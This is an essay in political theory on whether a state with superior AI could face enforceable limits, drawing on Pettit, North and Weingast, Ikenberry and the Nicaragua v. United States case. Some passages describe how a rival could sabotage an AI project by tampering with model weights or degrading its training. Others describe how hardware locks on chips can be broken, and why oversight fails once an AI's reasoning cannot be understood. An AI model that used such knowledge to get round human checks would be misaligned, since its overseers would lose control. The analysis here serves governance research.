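A limit on any of these uses is enforceable if the superior power would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and if that loss does not depend on the superior power's own wishes. The superior power itself, the states it might harm, or a third party or device could enforce such a limit.

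### A power that binds itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that no sovereign can bind itself, because a ruler who can make laws can also repeal the ones that trouble him, and "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A state that outlaws AI attacks on its neighbours can change the law, or its leader can sign a secret exemption.

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe an apparent counterexample in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings of England forced their subjects to lend them money, often failed to repay it, and dismissed judges who got in the way. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, judges became harder to dismiss, and a king who returned to the old habits risked the fate of Charles I or James II. Lenders became more willing to lend to the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost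 £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to about 8 per cent five years later. Other economic historians doubt that the constitution explains much of the fall in interest rates.

Even if North and Weingast are right, they don't really contradict Hobbes's claim that a sovereign cannot bind himself, because members of Parliament with money at stake bound the king. An arrangement like this benefits foreigners only when harming them would also harm somebody at home. Dutch investors bought a good deal of British government debt in the eighteenth century without having a vote in Britain, and they were fairly safe because a government that defaulted on them would also have defaulted on its own wealthy citizens.

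A superior AI power's domestic institutions would protect foreigners unevenly. If its government wanted to plant a hidden flaw in software used worldwide, its own banks would be at risk and would oppose the plan. But an attack on one foreign country's power grid would hurt almost nobody at home, so few people there would have a reason to stop it.

The international relations scholar John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state can benefit from limiting its own power over other states. He studies countries that win a major war and suddenly become far more powerful than any other. Some of them bind themselves to institutions that give weaker states a voice. In return, the weaker states accept the new order, so the victor doesn't have to coerce them, and it locks in arrangements that will still favour it when its power declines. His best example is the United States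 after 1945, with NATO and the economic institutions that came out of the Bretton Woods conference. He thinks democracies do this better than other states because foreigners can observe their politics and lobby their governments.

The American record is mixed. The United States kept troops in Europe for decades and gave its allies real influence. But in August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central promise of the Bretton Woods system, without consulting the allies first. The institutions had given the United States more to lose by breaking the promise, and he decided that breaking it was still worthwhile. Ikenberry's argument also assumes that the victor expects to decline. An AI power that expected its lead to keep growing would have less reason to protect itself against future weakness.

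### The voluntary pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee this work.

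Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

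For weaker states, the more serious gap is in what the companies promised. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that they promised to keep their models from breaking into or using computer systems in "unintended ways". This would not cover a model that broke into a foreign ministry on government orders, because its operators would have intended the break-in. The American government gave up nothing that it might want to do with AI abroad, and foreign governments have no standing to complain about a breach.

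The promises have at least become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a December meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether they meet those dates, but the board committees need only "aim to" meet by the end of January. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws one day. American courts could then enforce them, but the laws would still protect foreigners only incidentally. For now the government seems to be moving the other way. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a June order in which the president set up a scheme, also voluntary, for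 the government to scrutinise frontier models before release.

Anthropic's own pause pledge is a better test of self-binding because it lasted long enough to become inconvenient. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor that month, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a firm that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. But Anthropic had written the pledge and could rewrite it itself, and it did so when keeping the pledge looked like a disadvantage, much as Hobbes would have predicted.

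A firm with a big lead loses little by pausing, so a promise to pause becomes easier to keep as the lead grows. The same is true of a superior state's promise to slow down its research. But a promise not to attack other countries becomes harder to keep as the lead grows, because the state is likely to lose less by attacking.

### Reciprocal power

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit describes two ways to end domination. Under reciprocal power, the weaker party gains enough strength to defend itself or to punish whoever interferes. Under constitutional provision, an authority controlled by the people it governs takes away everyone's ability to interfere at will, as courts and police do within a country. Pettit prefers constitutional provision for citizens, but very little of it exists between states. The UN Security Council can authorise force against an aggressor, but any of its five permanent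 members, including the United States and China, can veto the decision.

Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that individuals may be free from domination only if all nations are equally powerful, so that none can arbitrarily impose its will on another without penalty, or if all nations join under a global sovereign that protects the weaker ones. A superior AI power rules out equality by definition, and nobody is close to creating a global sovereign, so on his account weaker states could not escape domination. But the penalty is what protects weaker states, and a state can impose one without being an equal. North Korea is weaker than the United States in almost every respect and still deters an invasion.

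Pettit's remedies for weaker states are coalitions and international bodies. A coalition trying to restrain an AI power would have considerable leverage through the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Japanese firms supply many of the specialised materials. Together these countries could refuse to supply a power that had used its AI to attack one of them. In a similar move, the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China in 2023.

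Restrictions on chip supplies would be harder to use against the United States, which organised the coalition against China. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they are sold, and Taiwan relies on American military support. A superior power could also draw members away from a coalition one at a time by offering its best models to any country that stayed out.

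An essay published by E-International Relations shows that Pettit is ambivalent about international bodies. He doubts that they can restrain the control that states exercise through greater economic power, diplomatic clout or strategic advantage. Yet he considers them part of the remedy because they get governments to discuss how to organise the world, which helps create a culture of international law. *Globalising Sovereignty* (2015), a law journal article that tests Pettit's theory against the practice of international economic law, notes that he opened an early conference paper on the subject with the words "I am no expert on the institutions of the international domain".

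Shared standards make it more embarrassing to break a rule, which may be enough to deter an open threat against an ally. But embarrassment seems a weak defence against hackers who expect to stay hidden, and the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure has this problem.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a much harsher form of reciprocal power, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under it, if one state seems to be heading for a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance that also overturns the nuclear balance, its rivals will disable its AI project before it succeeds. They think the AI superpowers are already in this situation, with no need for a treaty.

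The rivals would start by spying on the project to learn what to target. Hackers or insiders would then tamper with the model's parameters or degrade its training in ways that look like ordinary bugs. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary. They also argue that the target could not protect itself for long. Building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

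Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing not to fortify their facilities. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. But the United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was much weaker.

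Sabotage may also delay a determined state without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a model, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

Even if the threat works, it protects other states only from an attempt at monopoly. It would not stop a leading AI power from hacking a small neighbour's tax office, because no rival would bomb a data centre in response. Weaker states mostly lack the means to carry out the threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from "rogue actors", including small pariah states. Two superpowers that restrain each other are probably better for everyone else than a monopoly, but weaker states would have no control over either.

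The superpowers' power to sabotage AI projects would itself be hard to reconcile with freedom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its AI project to sabotage if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. For Lovett, power that depends on a rival's belief is arbitrary unless the rivals have agreed on public rules about which projects count as dangerous. A weaker state would also want to ban this same sabotage. A treaty could allow it only against projects that aim at monopoly, but each side would decide for itself which projects those were.

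### Whether mutual fear is freedom

Two AI powers that could each wreck the other's programme would be in much the same position as Schmidt's gunslingers, each of whom can shoot the other at will. Pettit's straight-talk test suggests that mutual fear gives some protection against domination, since Soviet and American leaders were blunt with each other during the Cold War and neither had to plead. If domination is mainly a matter of unequal status, as MacRae thinks, neither side dominated the other.

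But each side could have destroyed the other's cities, and the residents had no control over the decision. Lovett and Pettit look for protection so strong that the protected have no good reason to fear the other side. In a standoff, both sides have good reason to be afraid, and the arrangement works only as long as they are. It seems more accurate to call this security than freedom. It could still be the best arrangement available, and a weaker state that could join the standoff would be foolish to refuse on philosophical grounds.

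### Locks on the chips

A threat works only if somebody is willing to carry it out, so some researchers hope to build limits into the hardware instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, which would monitor the chip and could enforce agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering, and outsiders could audit the second processor's design instead of trusting its maker.

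A lock that limits a superior power could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives every chip a public key, a long number with which the chip can check a digital signature but cannot forge one.
2. Each month the data centre asks a group of keyholders from several countries for a licence, a short signed message that names the chips and an expiry date.
3. The chips check the signature. If no new licence arrives, they slow to a crawl when the old one expires.

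The keyholders can share the power to sign by using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and that each keyholder knows one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. With a curve of degree *m* − 1, any *m* keyholders can together find the secret, while fewer than *m* learn nothing about it. Newer methods let them sign without ever putting the secret together in one place.

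If *m* of *n* keyholders must sign a licence, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, a superior power that holds one key needs two others to sign. With a threshold of five, every keyholder has a veto, and a single hostile government could shut down the superior power's hospitals as well as its hacking operations. A licensing scheme strong enough to restrain the superior power could therefore give another government a way to dominate it.

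Such a lock can also stop all use of a chip more easily than it can stop particular uses. A chip does the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers, for a cancer study as for a computer break-in. It can measure how much computing a training run uses. It can also help to prove where it is, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server's signal within ten milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. But nobody has a reliable way for a chip to recognise espionage. In practice the keyholders would have to find out about a breach by other means and then refuse the next licence, so the lock would be a way to punish breaches without military force.

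The superior power could remove the lock because the chips would be in its own data centres, where its engineers could take them apart. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine and uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The state could also build new chips without the lock, if it had the factories.

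Older arrangements with several keys had similar weaknesses. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor nuclear missiles, and a British and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one. Britain could therefore stop a launch from its own soil, but it had no say over the rest of the American arsenal. Engineers can use the master key to the internet's address system only when at least three of a site's seven keyholders attend. These volunteers come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, whose government could presumably seize the equipment.

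The technology is immature. Phones and servers already contain secure modules that check signatures, and Nvidia has developed software that can estimate where its chips are, but the full design is still mostly a proposal. No leading AI state has publicly offered to let foreigners hold keys to its own data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" only in passing. A breakable lock can still be useful, however. If a superior power needed six months to remove the locks from its chips, and other states could see it happening, they would have six months' warning that it meant to break its promise.

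### When breaking a promise pays

Whoever enforces a limit, the superior power will be tempted to break it whenever the gain is bigger than the penalty. Suppose it has promised not to attack other countries' networks, and ten states have agreed to punish a breach. Each can impose a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 15. These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Situation | Gain from breach | Cost of breach | Does the promise hold? |
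|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| A crisis makes the attack more valuable | 40 | 15 | No |
| The power's lead has grown, so others can do it less harm | 10 | 5 | No |
| Four of the ten states drop out | 10 | 9 | No |

A promise to limit the use of AI looks solid in ordinary times, and a government that kept it for twenty years might be sincere. But the protection disappears in a crisis, when weaker states need it most. Secrecy, like a growing lead, lowers the expected penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty for a breach is 20 units and the chance of discovery is 75 per cent, the expected penalty is 15. If hackers can reduce that chance to 25 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 5. Limits on covert uses therefore depend heavily on inspection.

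The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a change in power can make even a good bargain impossible, which he called a commitment problem. In a simple example, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. The winner of a war would get all of it, each side would have an even chance of winning, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1. War today is then worth 4 to each side (half of 10, minus 1), while an even split without war is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

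Now suppose that from next year one of them would win nine wars out of ten. The weaker side could no longer credibly threaten to fight, because a one-in-ten chance of nine years' worth is only 0.9, less than the cost of the war. The stronger side could then take everything, whatever it had promised. The most the weaker side can get from peace is therefore everything there is to divide this year, worth 1, while war today is worth 4. The weaker side attacks now, although both would have been better off with the even split.

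Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A shift in power gives the declining side a motive to act, but other considerations can outweigh it.

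Most weaker states could not fight a superior AI power even today. They can make lesser threats, such as withholding chips or closing their markets, but these will lose force as the leader learns to do without those chips and markets. In the illustration, they should use the threats while a breach would still lose the leader 15, but that is also when the danger seems remote and the leader's offers look generous.

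Aschenbrenner's plan has the opposite timing. The United States would offer non-interference only once it was clearly winning, when its adversaries could do little to punish it for breaking its word. If automated research widens the lead as fast as some of the people surveyed by Amadori and colleagues expect, the penalty for a breach could fall from 15 to 5 within months, and a treaty that took years to negotiate would be out of date before anyone signed it.

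A leading state might still accept early limits out of self-interest. Neither the United States nor China can be sure which of them will be ahead in ten years, so each has some interest in restraining whoever wins. The leader may also want to reassure rivals who would otherwise sabotage its programme. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections.

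### The enforcement dilemma

If other states can make the leading power lose more than it gains by breaching limits on its use of AI, it seems odd to call that power superior to them. If they can't, the limits last only as long as its goodwill. So it seems that no power could be both superior and subject to enforceable limits.

A state with a long lead in AI is not necessarily ahead in every kind of power. It may still need Dutch chipmaking machines or foreign customers, and other states could use that dependence to enforce limits. Such limits would leave its AI lead intact but remove its ability to use that lead against others with impunity, which is what republican political theorists object to.

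AI is useful for almost everything, so a lead in AI may gradually remove the leading state's other weaknesses. A state with much better AI might learn to build its own lithography machines, find substitutes for the materials it imports, and improve its missile defences. Limits that other states can enforce early in the lead can therefore become voluntary later, even if the treaty's text stays the same.

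How soon this happens depends on the weaker state. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. In that case, Russia or France could still threaten nuclear retaliation if a superior power tried to destroy it, but neither could credibly threaten nuclear war over a stolen database or a disinformation campaign. Countries without nuclear weapons could not threaten nuclear retaliation at all, though some, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would still have a monopoly on something the superior power needs. Peru has neither nuclear weapons nor such a monopoly, so its protection would have to come from a coalition of other countries.

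A coalition strong enough to restrain a superior AI power would also be strong enough to coerce a weaker state such as Peru, which is Simpson's objection to Pettit applied to states. The coalition might never want to, but unless Peru had a share in deciding when it acts, the limits on the superior power would protect Peru only as long as the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments were willing to pay to enforce them.

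## Rights of affected states to contest decisions

A state has a right to contest a decision if it can challenge the decision before someone independent of the state that made it, and that state must change the decision when the challenge succeeds. Peru would depend less on the goodwill of richer countries if it could challenge the superior AI power's decisions itself.

Suppose the superior power wants to cut the number of advanced chips that Peru may buy. If it asks the Peruvian ambassador for an opinion first, it is consulting Peru, and it can ignore the answer. If Peru sends a letter of protest afterwards, it is petitioning, and nobody has to reply. If the cut requires Peru's agreement, Peru has a veto, which it can use without giving a reason. A right to contest lets Peru argue before a tribunal that the cut breaks an agreed rule, and get its allowance back if it wins, but it doesn't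 let Peru block the cut just because it dislikes it.

A superior power could accept a right to contest its decisions more easily than a veto, because it would lose a challenge only when it had broken a rule. This right may also be better for third countries. If every state had a veto over chip exports, one hostile government could block supplies to all its neighbours.

Affected states need more than a hearing to contest a decision. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) describes a democracy as contestatory to the extent that citizens can press policymakers to reconsider their decisions. It gives a British example in which critics of a government bill won in the House of Lords, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to force the bill through and was under no pressure to answer them.

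### What the right consists of

A working right to contest has six parts:

1. Standing: the affected state may bring the complaint itself.
2. Notice: it learns of the decision while it can still do something about it.
3. Reasons: the decision-maker has to state its grounds, so that there is something to argue against.
4. An impartial forum: the people who judge the complaint do not answer to either side.
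5. A remedy: they can order a change or compensation.
6. Compliance: the decision-maker obeys, or others make it costly not to.

A state's complaint can fail if there is no court to hear it or if the state lacks standing to bring it. Ethiopia and Liberia spent six years challenging South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 1966 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries lacked standing because they had no legal interest of their own in the matter.

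*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, when sentencing. The developer kept the program's method secret, so the reasons for its estimates were unavailable. The court could not compel disclosure and instead required judges to read a warning about the program's limits.

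Rost uses the European Union as an example of a missing remedy. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposed regulation on collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among member governments, but did not accept the parliaments' objections.

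Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American restrictions on online gambling, but the United States did not comply. In 2007, arbitrators ruled that Antigua could retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. That sum is trivial for the United States, which kept the restrictions.

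### Why the power to challenge may matter more than consent

In *Republicanism*, Pettit argues that power is not arbitrary if those subject to it can always contest it effectively, whether or not they consented to it. Consent is weak protection, partly because people give it when they have no good alternative. A man may sell himself into slavery to pay a debt, and a health minister may sign a contract for a foreign AI system because no other supplier is adequate. The minister's successors will also be bound by the contract.

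Pettit applies a similar idea to states and their citizens in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. He argues that, from a republican point of view, theories that base a state's legitimacy on the people's will are better than theories that justify it by its benefits or merits. Among theories based on the people's will, he argues, only one that requires control protects individuals from domination.

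The right to contest decisions also affects how a state sees a decision that goes against it. In his 2016 paper, Pettit proposes the tough-luck test for citizens and their government. Under this test, citizens should be able to put an unwelcome policy, such as a new prison in their neighbourhood, down to bad luck and have no reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it. A country that lost its chip allowance might see its loss this way if the rule applied to everyone and it had a fair hearing, but probably not if the loss came the week after it criticised the superior power.

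Still, a country that withholds consent may avoid becoming dependent, whereas a right to contest a decision is often useful only after the decision has caused harm.

To contest a decision, an affected state also needs a standard to appeal to. Pettit wants international organisations to keep to standards that all their members can recognise. A bill of rights partly provides such a standard for citizens, as Democratic Audit points out. There is no equivalent for AI, so a complaint would have to rest on a treaty, general rules such as the ban on the use of force, or the superior power's own published criteria. If there are no published criteria, as with the American order of June 2026, a foreign customer cannot even argue that officials misapplied them.

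Lovett might be satisfied if independent judges held the superior power to its own criteria, but Pettit would also want weaker states to be able to challenge those criteria.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In April 1984, Nicaragua filed a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, the best-known attempt by a small country to take a superpower to court. The United States was funding and arming the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA had mined Nicaragua's harbours.

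The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. In 1946 the United States accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, promising to answer claims from any state that had made the same promise. It also agreed to give six months' notice before ending that commitment. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that, effective immediately, its promise no longer covered disputes with Central American countries.

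The judges held the United States to its six months' notice and rejected its argument that Nicaragua had never properly completed its own 1929 acceptance. In November 1984 they ruled by fifteen votes to one that they had jurisdiction. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether, which it has never renewed.

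The court went ahead without the United States and delivered its judgment in June 1986. By twelve votes to three, it rejected the US claim to have been defending El Salvador, and held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It told the United States to stop and to pay compensation, with the amount to be settled later.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. In October 1986, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply with the Court's judgment in favor of Nicaragua, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3, but it cannot enforce judgments. The United States also enacted $100 million in new aid to the contras in the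 month of the veto.

Nicaragua won its case against the United States but never received any compensation. In 1990 its voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that depended on American aid. Washington pressed the new government to give up the claim, and it did so in 1991.

The 1986 judgment made the claim of self-defence much harder to sustain, and a government that makes this claim usually wants other governments to believe it. Pettit thinks that states which flout the ideal of free peoples lose some influence over others, because nearly all states profess to share it. The judgment probably had an effect of this kind, though nobody can measure it. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988 for other reasons.

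The judgment in Nicaragua's case also became a leading statement of the law on force and intervention. The court drew on it in 2005 when it ruled for the Democratic Republic of Congo against Uganda. Uganda began paying compensation in 2022. The judgment therefore helped another country, though that country's opponent was not a superpower.

The six-month notice period is worth copying because it kept the United States under the court's jurisdiction, at least formally, after it no longer wanted to be. A treaty on AI could require five years' notice, which is longer than most governments last. But the judges could only rule against the United States, not make it obey, so a longer notice period would not have got Nicaragua its compensation.

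Parts of Nicaragua's case against the United States would be harder to prove if the attack had used AI. Mines in a harbour are easy to notice, and American officials had partly admitted to laying them. Even so, the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities, because it lacked proof that American officials had controlled those operations. A state that attacked its neighbours through a private AI company or a loosely connected group of hackers could use the same defence.

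### Where a state could take a complaint about AI

Today, neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which Nicaragua relied on when it sued the United States in 1984. To bring a case there, a country wronged by either state's use of AI would need that state's consent or a treaty that sends disputes to the court.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel writes yearly reports but does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, so they do not cover much of what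 weaker states fear.

Every UN member can speak at the Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot grant a state any remedy. The panel may prove more useful, although states cannot bring complaints to it. For example, if its reports explained how to tell when someone had deliberately degraded a model, a weaker state could cite them as evidence elsewhere.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that these would include a channel for AI incidents, and the next exchange is due by November. If the channel works, each government will be able to ask the other to explain an alarming event. The channel has no judge, and other countries have no part in it.

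Allies can lobby, and this sometimes works. When the Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's limits on chip exports in May 2025, one reason it gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. American chipmakers had also lobbied hard against the rule, so it is hard to tell how much the allies' complaints mattered. In the same week, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could offer very large investments, announced deals for large data centres that would use American chips.

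Pettit's *Republicanism* distinguishes decisions reached by bargaining from decisions reached by debate. Only those with something to offer or withhold can influence a bargain, while anyone with a good argument can contest a decision reached by debate, because it rests on reasons. Lobbying is mostly bargaining, so it works best for countries that already have leverage and therefore need it least.

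The WTO has something closer to a court. Its rules forbid most limits on exports, and China filed a complaint under them against American chip controls in December 2022. But the rules make an exception for measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States insists that judges may not review its use of this exception. The United States has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few members to hear new cases since December 2019, so a state that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Small countries have won cases at the WTO, and in 1997 the United States let its limit on Costa Rican underwear expire after losing one.

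The United States also lets foreign organisations ask to be removed from its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy certain American technology, including advanced chips. The government publishes its reasons for each listing, usually in a sentence or two. A committee from the same departments that make the listings decides on removal requests, and it can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

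The scores below are rough, and "partly" covers a good deal of variation.

| Forum | Standing | Notice | Reasons | Impartial forum | Remedy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, in Nicaragua's case | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
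| US–China talks | Only those two | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Allied lobbying | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| World Trade Organization | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| American Entity List review | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The American government can be relied on to carry out the Entity List committee's decisions, but it also makes those decisions. None of these forums could both hear a complaint about a covert AI operation and have its ruling obeyed.

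### Whose complaint counts

The founders of a tribunal for AI disputes would have to decide whether dictatorships could use it. Pettit's restriction to representative states would exclude oppressive ones, although he thinks a state can qualify without being fully democratic. He fears that protecting oppressive states from domination could amount to "licensing wholesale mayhem or murder".

His worry is reasonable, since a dictator could go to the tribunal to keep the AI systems that help his police find dissidents. But Nicaragua's case shows how a superior power could abuse the restriction. The Sandinistas held an election in November 1984, which the main opposition coalition boycotted and the American government called a sham. If only representative states had standing, Washington would surely have argued that Nicaragua had none, and the judges would have had to assess the election before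 they could consider the mines.

Gädeke bases her objection to the restriction on the theory of group agents that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. Suppose three ministers agree to buy a foreign AI system for hospitals only if it is both safe and affordable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. Two of the three believe the system is safe and two believe it is affordable, but two would vote against buying it. To be consistent, the group has to give up one of these majority views, and it may end up buying a system that most of its members oppose.

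A group can therefore have a view that differs from its members' views. Gädeke concludes that dominating a group wrongs its members by interfering with choices they can only make together, such as whether to have free public health care, even if each member is otherwise left alone.

It is less obvious that a foreign power which controls a dictator also dominates his people, since most of them have no share in the state's choices. Gädeke argues that it does, because even a people without a voice can take over the institutions that govern it, and outside domination weakens this ability. In her example, a small country, A, is ruled by a dictator and dominated by a far more powerful neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator to found a free state, but they can carry out their plans only as long as B approves or is indifferent.

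The guerrillas could inherit a country whose banks, tax offices and hospitals all run on B's AI models. If the old dictatorship had no right to contest B's decisions about those models, the new government might have to prove it was representative before it could contest them, and B would have a strong incentive to dispute its proof.

Pettit, like the philosophers Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, allows that dominating an oppressive state might be justified if it made the people there freer overall. Gädeke asks who would judge whether they were freer. If the powerful state judges for itself, it already has the uncontrolled power that needs justifying, even if its reasons are good. She also points out that outside domination can strengthen local elites.

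Gädeke thinks a particular act of interference against a dictator may be justified under common institutions, but a standing power to interfere at will may not. A tribunal open to every state could therefore rule against a dictator. It could also let a superior power refuse to sell surveillance systems to the dictator's police, provided the refusal followed a common rule and someone other than that power judged whether the rule applied. Gädeke wants individuals as well as states to have stronger ways of contesting what international bodies do.

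In practice, Gädeke and Pettit may not differ much. Pettit accepts that there can be pragmatic reasons for treating some unrepresentative states as legitimate, for instance so that their citizens can appeal against them to international bodies. But a pragmatic concession can end when it becomes inconvenient, and in a dispute over AI, the superior power is the state most likely to find it inconvenient. So Gädeke's rule is safer for deciding who may contest decisions.

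### Contesting what one cannot understand

Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as monitoring compliance with treaties, and human institutions entitled to suspend or replace it. He argues that this arrangement would still fail, because theories of good government depend on an unstated assumption that the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Pettit's kind of control, for example, requires people to be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary.

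Rost argues that in ordinary institutions, different checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank may keep its reasoning secret, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a replacement. These checks all depend on the legislators' ability to judge the bank's performance. If the bank's abilities exceeded theirs so far that they could not judge its performance at all, every check would weaken at once.

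A weaker state's right to contest decisions would weaken if the state could not understand them, even if it formally kept its standing and a remedy. Notice does not help a state that cannot recognise an interference. Reasons are useless if nobody can follow them, and an impartial judge who cannot follow them has to guess.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people have no access to it, as with COMPAS, and disclosure or better tools might fix that. It is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even if they saw all of it. He thinks only incomprehensibility makes legitimacy impossible in principle. If a government withholds the evidence for an export ban because it is classified, the ban is opaque, but the government could still show the evidence to judges in a closed session.

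His argument concerns an AI that governs people. It does not carry over directly to a state that is ahead in AI, because officials in Washington or Beijing have the same kind of mind as officials in Lima. Nicaragua's lawyers had to understand only that there were mines in the harbour and that the law forbade them, not how the CIA reached its decision. Many decisions about AI, such as refusing a licence or ending a service, would be just as easy to understand.

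A right to contest decisions is hard to use when the superior power relies on judgments that only its AI can make. Suppose it cuts off a Peruvian laboratory because its model predicts that the laboratory will cause an epidemic. If nobody can follow the model's reasoning, even the officials who cut off the laboratory cannot explain the decision, and Peru has nothing to rebut. A tribunal could refuse to accept reasons that human experts cannot check. This would sometimes block action on a correct prediction, and Rost notes that a superintelligence held to reasoning humans can follow would lose the advantage that made it useful. These losses may be acceptable for decisions that harm another country.

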